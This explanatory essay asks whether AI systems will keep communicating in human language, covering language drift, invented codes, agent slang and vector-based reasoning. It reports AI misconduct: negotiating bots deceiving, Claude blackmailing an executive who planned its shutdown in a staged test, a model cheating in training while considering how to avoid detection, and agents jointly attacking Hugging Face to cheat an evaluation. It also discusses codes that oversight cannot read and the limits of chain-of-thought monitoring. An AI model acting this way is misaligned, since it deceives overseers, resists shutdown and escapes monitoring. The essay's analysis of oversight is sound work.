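# Will advanced AI systems keep communicating with people?

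## What would it mean for machines to stop communicating with people?

Most people who use artificial intelligence type or speak a request in a natural language, such as English, and get an answer in the same language. These systems are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of them also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers set up groups of them to work together by passing messages. Most of that writing is in human language too, so for now people can often find out what a system is doing by reading what it writes.

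There is no guarantee that AI systems will keep communicating with people. They use human language because of how people trained them, and a system built or trained differently might keep it for some purposes and drop it for others. A machine could stop communicating by falling silent, or it could keep chatting as pleasantly as before while conveying little information.

### How a language model comes to speak

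Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". The tokens come from a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model looks up a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each token. These numbers form an activation vector, and from this point on the model represents information only in vectors.

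The vectors then pass through a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model mixes in information from earlier tokens and recalculates the vectors. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example. Researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, they found an internal pattern linked to the word "spider", which appears neither in the phrase nor in Claude's answer, "8". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", which shows that the answer depended on an intermediate step that Claude never wrote down.

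After the last layer, the model uses its final vector to give every token on the list a score, z, for how well that token would fit next. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Software picks one token, usually a likely one. Each run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes.

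Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the strongest models cannot solve a complex problem in a single pass, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back in and continue from there. The text a model writes for itself while working out an answer is called its chain of thought. Developers could reduce the need for it by letting a model do more computation before writing each token (recurrent depth) or by letting it carry vectors forward over long stretches without writing any readable text (neuralese).

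The model produces English because of its training. Nothing in the arithmetic requires English, and the same machinery can learn to continue protein sequences. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a vast body of mostly human writing and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. (Formally, it reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token.) A program that predicts human writing well can also produce it, but at this stage it only continues text. If asked a question, it may well reply with three more, as if continuing a quiz.

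Post-training turns it into an assistant. In a common version, people compare or rate its answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the language model shifts towards answers that score well. People tend to prefer answers they can follow, so readable prose wins. One effect shows up in word choice. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review studies of why models overuse words such as "delve" and "meticulous". Neither the models' architecture nor their training data accounts for the habit, and the evidence points to the training on human feedback. (People have since caught the habit themselves: the same words rose abruptly in podcasts after ChatGPT's release.)

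Post-training also changes what happens before the model writes anything. Anthropic studied a case where a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without realising it. Patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the post-trained assistant while it is still reading the message, whereas in the version with only pretraining they appear once it begins its reply.

Models use human language because they are trained on human text and on people's ratings. But people who rate a model's answers don't have to rate the reasoning behind them. When a program rewards the model only for a correct result, the reasoning stays in English largely because the model started out with English.

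### Three channels

Xie and Alanwar ask whether language should keep the four roles it now has in AI systems: input, output, internal representation and the link between agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). Input matters least here, since a machine could keep reading English without writing any. People could lose the other three channels: a system's output to people, its messages to other machines, and the text it writes for itself while reasoning.

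An AI system can stop using one channel of communication and keep the others. In a hackathon demonstration that circulated online in early 2025, two voice agents began a conversation in English, confirmed that they were both AIs, and switched to a modem-like stream of sound that no human listener could follow. They could still have spoken English with the next human caller. The demonstration was staged, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show how easily it can. A system can also talk to people without writing to itself. Early chatbots answered without first writing out any working, and few of their users missed it.

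Xie and Alanwar would deliberately give up that last channel. They argue that models should use language for input and output but not for internal reasoning, because in the human brain language serves as a code shared between speakers while much of the thinking happens elsewhere. They accept that outsiders could then no longer audit the reasoning, which seems a serious loss. The brain shows that a mind can work well this way, but people's thoughts are also private, which is one reason companies have auditors, so the comparison gives no reason to worry less about oversight.

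The channels also depend on one another. People can check a system's public statements against its chain of thought, and Hashim notes that OpenAI credited chain-of-thought monitoring with helping it catch misbehaviour in a model it was training. If a system kept talking to people but stopped writing its reasoning, they would have little besides its statements to rely on.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on loans, and the system turns down a woman who wants to buy a van.

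Under full retention, machines keep talking to people, and what they say conveys the substance of what they know and intend. For example, a system tells a loan applicant that it turned her down because her debts are too high for her income. That is the actual reason, and she will get the loan if she pays off her credit card.

Under retention in form only, machines keep talking to people but no longer convey what matters about their reasoning or aims. For example, a loan applicant gets a courteous letter saying she was turned down because of her debts. The decision was actually based on something in her spending that the letter doesn't mention, so paying off her card won't help. This outcome is the hardest to notice because the letter can be identical to one that gives the real reason.

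Researchers have already found some evidence of a gap like this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activation vectors into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the method found signs that Claude thought it was being tested 16% of the time, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. Unspoken suspicion can also affect behaviour. In another staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail in the unmodified test, but sometimes did when Anthropic suppressed its internal patterns for ideas such as "fake" and "fictional". Someone who read only its words would therefore have put too much trust in its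 good conduct.

It would be an exaggeration to call that retention in form only. Most of what Claude says in such tests may be informative, and people leave things out too. It differs from full retention in degree, and a sensible place to draw the line is where the missing part would have changed the listener's decision.

Under mediated retention, people understand the most capable machines only through other machines that translate. In the bank example, the bank's system would produce only numbers, and a second program would turn them into the woman's letter. The loan officer couldn't check the letter against the numbers, except perhaps by asking a third program. Anthropic's method already works somewhat like this. One copy of Claude puts an activation vector into words, another copy tries to rebuild the vector from those words alone, and the closer the match, the better the explanation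 scores. The method, which also produced the percentages above, makes mistakes. In one case it reported a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the original text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but Anthropic concedes that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check.

Under abandonment, machines no longer maintain any channel that people can use. The woman's loan application goes to a set of systems that handle applications among themselves. She receives neither a loan nor a letter, and nobody at the bank has anywhere to send a question about it.

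### Ability, habit and motive

A machine might end up in any of the worse outcomes because it cannot explain itself, because it has lost the habit of doing so, or because it benefits from keeping quiet.

Evidence from people and machines suggests that language and reasoning are partly separate, so a machine that gets better at reasoning may not get better at explaining itself. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe, as Xie and Alanwar recount. When Anthropic removed from Claude the small set of word-linked patterns that included "spider", Claude still spoke fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning. In a related experiment, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was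 in French, but continued it in good Spanish. The researchers produced these results by altering the model's internals, and an unaltered model may never show this kind of separation.

Whether machines make a habit of communicating with people depends on what training rewards and what developers build. The two agents in the hackathon demonstration knew enough English for their conversation, but they stopped using it because another code was available and no person was taking part. Someone could have told them to keep using English.

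A motive to stop communicating requires more of the machine, which must have aims that silence or concealment would serve. Anthropic reports one suggestive case, in which its model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and its translated activations showed it considering how to avoid detection. There is a much larger dispute about whether more capable systems would, on balance, have reasons to talk or to keep quiet.

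The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Requiring every system to log its reasoning in English would help a good deal if systems had simply got out of the habit of communicating with people. It would not help with an idea that English cannot express, and a system that was hiding something could still keep a log that looked flawless.

### An old question

These worries are older than language models. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that could learn. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers, partly because they could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. Intellectuals afraid for their jobs would still have plenty to do, "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Eventually, he said, we should expect the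 machines to take control. The machines he described still communicate, but people have trouble keeping up with them. Scholars disagree about how much of this was a joke.

The statistician I. J. Good made communication a condition of safety. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine must therefore be willing and able to tell people this, and people must understand the answer, though Good does not spell out that last requirement.

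Good expected the machine to use ordinary language well, because its instructor would need language to teach it quickly, and later it would need language to teach the instructor. He thought it possible that natural languages, "or something analogous to them", were essential to scientific imagination. If so, a machine that did science would always need some such language, though it might not be one that people could read. He was confident only about the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

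The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argued in *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015) that machines could not simply copy their internal representations to one another, because machines with different experiences would represent things differently. They would need a shared language, and if they used English, they would soon change it into something else. His company had trained an image-recognition system to identify 10,000 kinds of everyday object, and the system had also learned to make many useful distinctions for which people have no names. Wolfram expected machines to keep coining terms for such things. If they produced a language entirely of their own, he wrote, people could expect "to be left behind". He was promoting his own programming language as an alternative, but his argument does not depend on it. His claim about copying is weaker, because two copies of the same model have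 had the same training, and Xie and Alanwar report that some groups of agents already pass each other internal data instead of text.

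## Do AI agents keep to human language when they talk to each other?

Facebook researchers saw programs begin to turn English into something else two years after Wolfram predicted that machines would soon do so. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate over how to split a small set of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and neither scored anything unless the two agreed on a split.

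The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too quick to compromise, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The programs practised by negotiating with each other. When both were learning, they drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one program as it was after the imitation stage, let only the other learn, and trained the learner on human dialogue again after every four updates.

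That largely worked. The trained negotiator beat the purely imitative one by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2 and could still talk to people. Some negotiators also learned to deceive in good English, feigning interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession.

The paper mentions the drift only in passing, but newspapers covered it heavily. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and then continued their work. Many reports, however, suggested that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) recalls a Telegraph headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), by contrast, reported that nobody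 had shut down any AI, and attributed the odd messages to a software bug.

It is less clear whether the bots had a language at all. Kahn reads a line like "i i can i i i everything else" as an efficient way of claiming three items and leaving the rest, whereas The Register treats the transcript as nonsense. To settle the question, someone would have to change the number of i's and see whether the other bot behaved differently.

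### How a code drifts

Suppose two agents can talk about a book, a hat and a ball. The sender sees one of these objects and says "book", "hat" or "ball". The receiver hears the word and picks an object. Both earn a point if the receiver picks the object the sender saw.

At first they choose at random and succeed a third of the time. Say their first success comes when the sender sees the hat and says "ball", and the receiver picks the hat. Training makes both choices more likely, perhaps raising each from 1/3 to 1/2. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, the pair's chance of success with the hat rises from 1/3 to 5/12, so using "ball" for the hat will probably earn more points and become more likely still. The receiver now picks the hat half the time when it hears "ball", so the sender does better using another word for the ball.

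There are six ways to match three words to three objects one to one. Only one gives the words their English meanings, but all six earn the full score, so the score doesn't favour English.

Facebook's agents started out in English, so if they had swapped "hat" and "ball" halfway through training, they would have lost points until both had adjusted. But much of an English sentence can change without lowering the score. If the receiver needs only the word "hat", then "I would like the hat, please" scores no higher than "hat hat hat". Random changes accumulate, the partner adapts to them, and eventually proper English may even score worse than the new code. This is language drift, the gradual departure of a trained system's words from their ordinary human meaning or grammar. Training with a frozen partner prevents it because the partner can't adapt to the changes, so only English earns points.

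### When invented codes look like human ones

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents that invent a code from scratch arrive at something like a human language. They used a small world of 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). One agent sees an object. The other has to find out two of its properties, say colour and shape, and may ask two one-word questions. The words mean nothing at the start. The researchers held back a fifth of the objects during training to see whether the agents could use the finished code to describe something new.

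When both agents had 64 words, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of words. This worked for every object in training but in only 25.6% of tests on new objects, which had not been assigned a pair.

The researchers then allowed the agents three question words and twelve answer words, exactly enough for one question word per property and one answer word per value. The agents didn't use them that way. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, and the score on new objects rose only to 38.5%.

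The agents developed a consistent code once the researchers limited the answering agent to four words and wiped its memory between questions. The questioning agent always used "X" to ask about colour and "Y" to ask about shape, and the answer "1" meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". The agents could combine these parts to describe objects they had never encountered, and they got 74.4% right. The code still wasn't English, but a person could learn it from a list of 15 meanings.

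So agents can solve a task perfectly with a code that no person would find natural, and in this experiment they moved towards a better one only under strict limits. That is a little discouraging, since engineers usually try to give machines more memory, not less. But product numbers work only when there are few enough things to list, and agents that keep meeting new things need words they can recombine, as people do.

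### Tying words back to the world

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game that let them measure drift at every step. One agent translates a French picture caption into English. A second agent reads only the English and translates it into German. Both start as ordinary translation programs, but the first agent's reward then depends only on the German.

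The table gives scores on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With no constraint, the German improved while the English deteriorated. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", with "table" repeated several more times. The second agent still correctly produced the German word for "man", even though the English message had left out "man".

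To hold the English in place, Lee and colleagues added a term to the reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β · log p(message)

The first part is high when the message helps the second agent produce the right German. The second part is high when a language model trained on human English gives the message a high probability, and β sets how much that counts. The added term helps with grammar, but it doesn't ensure that words keep their usual meanings. Two agents could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion, and the language model would still give the sentence a high probability. Similarly, in the game with three objects, "ball" is still an English word when the agents use it to mean the hat.

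The agents did something similar. In one run that didn't reward messages for matching the picture, "punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 captions that should have said "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The researchers therefore added that reward to the existing one, and found no more such swaps when they used both.

Keeping the English readable also improved the German. But a program that translated directly from French to German scored 30.7, higher than any of the pairs. If readable messages are worth having, it is partly because people want to read them, and getting them may mean accepting a slightly worse result.

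*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes several remedies for language drift as penalties on the gap between P, the agents' probabilities for different messages, and Q, those of a model trained on human captions. One common measure of the gap is the sum of P(m) · log(P(m)/Q(m)) over all messages m, which is zero when the two match. Agents penalised on this full measure did worse at both the language and the task than a baseline without the penalty, mainly because the measure also pushes agents to vary their messages. A version that rewarded plausible messages without encouraging variety beat the baseline on both counts, but allowed more drift than the paper's own method. Someone also has to decide whether to include such a term and how much weight to give it.

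### Agents that start with human text

Today's agents are mostly language models, trained on far more human writing than the agents of 2017. Many also keep the same internal numbers after a company releases them, so a successful conversation can't reinforce a code as it did at Facebook. They can still pick up a code from their instructions or from the conversation itself, because a model predicts its next words from everything it has just read.

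Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to invent languages without training them to do so. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to pick it out. The researchers told the sender to use ordinary language, to invent a concise language, or to invent one that an outside observer wouldn't understand.

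When OpenAI's GPT-4o had about ten characters to describe a flag, it reached 89% accuracy in its own concise language and 79% in ordinary English. When limited to a single word, it also coined new ones without being told to. Some of these, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand, but others, such as "Blorple", need explaining.

How well a receiver understood the secret languages depended a lot on which model it used. When GPT-4o described flags to another copy of itself and shared its dictionary, the receiver was right 98% of the time. When the receiver had to make up its own dictionary from the same pictures, it was right 71% of the time. For a receiver built on the Chinese model Qwen, accuracy fell from 94% with the shared dictionary to 43% with its own. Similar models apparently invent similar codes, so they can partly guess each other's.

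The secrecy was fairly weak. A copy of GPT-4o that didn't know there was a code scored 53%, where blind guessing would give 10%. Fifteen human volunteers scored 31%, compared with 85% when they were given ordinary descriptions. Nobody in the experiment seriously tried to crack the code. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at both hiding meanings and finding them.

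A tight budget for messages can have a similar effect. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents with such a budget had to pass on procedures, such as playing a gentle tone near all six faces of an object for 12 seconds. Agents in the most successful runs invented codes that most people would struggle to read, while those in the least successful runs used abbreviated English and ran out of budget. This comparison covers only the extremes, so it doesn't show how a typical run went, but it suggests that there is a limit to how much abbreviating English can save.

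### Moltbook and its secret language

In early 2026 a site called Moltbook let AI agents post messages while people could only watch. Some posts called for encrypted channels, and one tech site reported that an agent wanted others to invent a secret language to avoid humans. Elon Musk said this was the very early stages of the singularity.

There are more ordinary explanations. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about plotting robots and posts by people asking to continue a conversation in private. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the Facebook experiment, told Kahn that the models had probably also been trained on text about his negotiating bots. "At this point, we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," he said. Once one agent posts about robot consciousness, any agent that reads the post becomes more likely to write something similar.

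It is also unclear how many of the posts agents wrote on their own, since owners could tell them what to write. A researcher traced two of the three most popular screenshots about private communication to human accounts promoting AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents want to avoid human readers. Its posts can still pose a risk to people who run agents. Security researchers found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 2.6% of posts, and such instructions can do harm even when they are written in ordinary human language.

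### Slang in the simulated towns

Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, gave agents more time to form habits by running eight simulated towns of ten agents each for 16 days. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post on the study, describes towns where agents had jobs, earned money, voted and built up reputations. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth mixed several.

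The agents soon developed slang. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, agents said "the ledger remembers" to mean that past actions would count against you. One agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning it had improved with each of three reviews. Emergence had not asked the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so.

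According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of the messages from agents built on Google's Gemini at one point in the first days. The share reached about 50% for OpenAI's agents, over 40% for Claude's and about 20% for DeepSeek's. ИноСМИ's *Эксперты бьют тревогу* (2026), a Russian translation of the Guardian's article on the study, adds that the agents' language became less clear the more they talked.

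Agents can develop such habits without further training. Baronchelli has studied a simple version, the Naming Game, for twenty years. Players meet in pairs, each proposes a name for the same thing, and both remember what happened. No player sees the whole group, yet the group can eventually settle on one name. This happened with people in a 2015 experiment and with language models in 2025. In the towns, the agents could reuse an expression that had once saved an explanation, because it stayed in their memories.

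Baronchelli cautions that the study doesn't show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding anything. Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody knows how regularly this happens. SmarterArticles describes the slang as compression, because a reader who learns what "cold hands" means can work out the strange sentence about the paper. Heavy use of slang doesn't always make agents hard to follow. Agents built on a model from the French company Mistral used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, and reviewers could still read most of what they wrote.

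These are good replies to the claim that machines have a secret language, but they are less reassuring for anyone who has to supervise the machines. A person can learn one town's slang, but keeping up with eight towns' slang as it changes from week to week would be a lot of work, and a supervisor who checks the messages only occasionally would usually not know the current terms. Mixing models may help, as Downes (2026) notes in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that agents used less slang where different models took part.

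A more serious case came from OpenAI's own tests. Agents discovered a shared message board and, as Baronchelli recounts, worked out rules for leaving messages and managing resources. Words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" came to carry authority, and some agents began signing messages cryptographically after they met impostors. Agents also worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. Some messages were in plain English, while others were long strings of capitals and abbreviations. Investigators could still establish that some agents had recognised the attack as wrong and joined in anyway. The shared conventions made the attack easier to organise, though they didn't cause it.

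### What agents use at work

Working agents usually communicate in natural language inside a structured format. Anthropic released one such format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect models with tools and data. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary words and a list of the inputs it needs. For a weather tool, the model might read the description and send back a request with a city and a date filled in.

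Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, connects AI agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, and other agents send it tasks containing text, files or structured data. Software reads the labels on these parts, but the text might be an ordinary English request such as "Find me a flight to Lisbon under €200".

These formats make it easier to keep a record of who sent what to whom, but they don't guarantee that anyone can read it. An agent could fill the text field with invented codes and the message would still be valid.

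The two voice agents in the hackathon demonstration also used a format that people had prepared. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, who called the demonstration Gibberlink, had told the agents to switch from speech to tones if they found that they were both AIs. They also supplied ggwave, an existing program that converts text to tones and back. The tones carried ordinary text, which appeared on the screen. Anyone with the same free software could decode them, but other listeners would need a transcript.

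### Is English any good for machines?

People shaped language around what they can say, hear and remember. Carmeli and colleagues suggest that these limits could hold machines back in some tasks, and their results with flags offer modest support. Niall Curry, a linguist at Birmingham, told the Guardian that agents may simplify their language to save on computing. English is also vague. If one agent tells another to report "high-risk" cases, the first may mean anything worrying while the second takes it to mean only emergencies, and neither will notice the mismatch.

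The savings from invented words may be smaller than they look, though. Carmeli and colleagues counted words and characters, not tokens, and "blorple" probably takes several tokens where a common English word takes one. A shorter message on the page could therefore take just as many steps to write. (Agents that pass each other vectors avoid this problem altogether.)

English also has the advantage that every major model already knows it. When GPT-4o described flags in its secret language without sharing the dictionary, a receiver built on Mistral's Pixtral model got only 22% right. Agents from two companies would have to agree on a code before they could work together, and agree again after one company changed its model. In English they can start at once, and if the job goes wrong, a person can read the messages to find out why. Carmeli and colleagues also note that natural language copes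 well with noise and ambiguity, and they don't yet know whether invented languages would.

Whether agents keep to human language probably depends on which agents are talking. Agents from different companies have good reason to stay with English, especially when they keep meeting new tasks. A private code makes more sense for many copies of one model doing the same job millions of times, because small savings add up and every copy can learn the same code. Those copies will often work inside a single company, where outsiders are least likely to see their messages.

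Changes in training could also lead agents away from human language. Batra told Kahn that some researchers want reinforcement learning to play a far greater role, perhaps with agents that keep learning as they work. Kahn thinks it quite likely that such agents would develop private ways of communicating if they had to cooperate. As with the Facebook negotiators, whether these much more capable agents kept to human language would depend partly on whether their training rewarded them for it.

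Agents could also communicate in any code and translate only the final result into human language. This might be efficient, and it would be fine for a weather forecast. But someone investigating the attack on Hugging Face would need to know what the agents had told each other, and the agents' final report might leave that out.

### Checking that agents mean the same thing

Even agents that keep to English can mean different things by the same word. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether agents agree on how to use each word. Two agents see the same examples and say whether a word such as "harmful" applies to each, or that they can't decide. Their answers go into a public record, and the word passes only if they rarely contradict each other. For important decisions, the agents use only words that have passed.

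A small sample can make two agents look more alike than they are, so the method works with a cautious estimate. If the agents contradict each other in a share p of k comparisons, it calculates an upper limit:

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z · √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

For 95% confidence, z is about 1.645. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons give an upper limit of 5.9%, so the word just passes if the maximum is 6%. With no contradictions in only 20 comparisons, the limit is 11.9% and the word fails. The agents must also give definite answers often enough that a word can't pass because they avoided the question.

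Schoenegger and colleagues tried this on two versions of a small language model that they had trained to moderate online content in different ways. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. However, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. The agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are words a moderator would need.

In simulations with six colour words, the method cut disagreement by 72%, from 7.4% to 2.1%, when the agents' meanings differed moderately. When the meanings were random, it cut disagreement by 96%, from 40.7% to 1.8%. The second figure overstates the benefit, because no words passed in 95 of 100 such runs. Rejecting them was correct, but it left the agents with almost no words to use with each other.

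Meanings can also change after a test. In another simulation, the researchers altered what one agent meant by a word, and disagreement on the approved vocabulary rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting revealed the changed word, and removing it brought disagreement back to about 2%. The agents could sometimes recover a removed word if one adopted the other's meaning and both retook the test.

The method tests single words, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes the agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably couldn't keep up a deception throughout the tests, but they suggest surprise tests as agents become more capable.

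The method compares the agents only with each other, which creates a further problem for human readers. If both agents called a child a "punk", they would never contradict each other, and the method would accept the word. Someone who read the examples in the public record could spot the mistake. It would be safer to have a person answer some of the same questions and to reject any word on which the agents agreed with each other but not with the person.

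## What do machines gain by passing vectors instead of words?

Even when agents agree on what every word means, they lose information each time they use one, because a model must first reduce its final vector to a single token. It could instead pass the vector itself to its own first layer or to another model. It could then do more computation between readable words and put more information into each message. Researchers have built both kinds of system, mostly small ones. The leading models still write out their reasoning, but in September 2026 a report that OpenAI had taken a step away from this caused a public dispute.

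### Why models write things down

If a coin is under one of five cups in a row, and the cups are moved according to a list of instructions such as "swap the second cup with the fourth", the obvious way to find the coin is to follow the swaps in order. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that depend on one another it can take in one forward pass, before it must produce a token. This limit is its serial depth. One forward pass may be enough for a short list of swaps, but a long list needs more steps than the layers allow. Shortcuts, such as working out both halves of the list at once and then joining the results, reduce the number of steps, but that number still grows with the length of the list.

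The model can get around the limit by writing down where the coin is after each swap, so that every pass has only one swap to work out. It has to write this down because of how its layers share information. When the model starts on a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the first layer can't use what the last layer just computed unless the model wrote it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore describes written reasoning as a bottleneck that long chains of thinking must pass through.

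Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision has to answer at once, it can solve only the problems that a shallow circuit can solve. It can't solve the five-cups problem once the list is long enough. If the same kind of transformer first writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple operations can solve. With enough steps, that covers practically everything an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. The proof shows only that a suitable transformer exists, and training might not find it. But when the researchers trained small transformers on tasks like the cups, written steps helped, especially in models with few layers.

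Safety researchers care about this because it gives them a reason to expect a model to write out its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call thinking out loud "necessary for hard tasks". Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some kinds of planning problems. A model with a complicated plot would have to write part of it down, where someone could read it. But a model could settle on a simple lie within a single pass, without writing out any reasoning.

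Layers are a rough measure of depth, since engineers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable token and the next, where each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. By this measure, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490. The largest model is about 27 times the size, but its depth is at most 11,662.

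Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar count and give a formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each vector holds, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 · (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the size of the vectors adds only 400. So a standard transformer can grow much larger without getting much deeper. Developers have gained extra steps by letting models write more. If a model passes vectors from one run of its layers to the next, the chain of steps continues without passing through a readable token, and depth can rise very fast.

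### Room for 128,000 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 128,000 bits, as much as 7,700 tokens. A model that passes on a single token instead of the vector can therefore lose most of the information. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether in late 2025, lists this loss first among the reasons to expect a switch to vectors. It argues that it would be strange if tokens that stand for "mouth noises" turned out to be the best language for such machines.

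Both figures are upper limits, though. After "once upon a", the word "time" carries almost no information, because everyone expects it. Likewise, the bits in a vector matter only if they affect whatever receives it. Developers often round off the numbers in vectors to save memory, and the models work nearly as well, so many of the 128,000 bits must have little effect.

The vector also gives the model less new information than its size suggests, because the model computed it from text it had already read. Even without the vector, later passes can use most of that earlier computation, though they can't start from its final result. A model therefore mainly gains computational depth by passing a vector to itself. A vector from another model may also contain new information, since the sender might have read a document that the receiver hasn't.

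A short message can also convey a lot if the sender and receiver have prepared for it. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The word is enough for a listener to picture something on four wheels, but it leaves out the detail. Across 17 languages, people convey about 39 bits per second, however fast they talk. Machines don't have to keep to that pace, but they do need a shared codebook, because a model can't use a vector it hasn't been trained to read.

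### Feeding vectors back as thoughts

In 2024 Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried letting a model reason in vectors. Their method, Coconut, sends the final vector back to the first layer without turning it into a token. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model switches back to text and answers.

The researchers started with a model that wrote all its steps in English. They then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. Picking a token is an all-or-nothing choice, so training can't work backwards through it to calculate how a slightly different thought would have changed the answer. With vectors it can, so training shapes each thought into whatever most helps the next pass, whether or not it means anything to a person.

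The results were mixed. On school maths problems, a small model (GPT-2, from 2019) got 34% right with vectors and 43% with written steps. On a logic puzzle that required searching through many links, it got 97% with vectors and 78% with written steps. But another method, which gradually trained the model to stop writing out its steps, got 98% on the same puzzle, so it is hard to credit the vectors with the improvement.

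The effect on depth is clearer. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the depth of a model of this kind by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of thoughts. For the model with a depth of 8,600 per pass, a thousand consecutive thoughts would give a total depth of 8.6 million. No openly available model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

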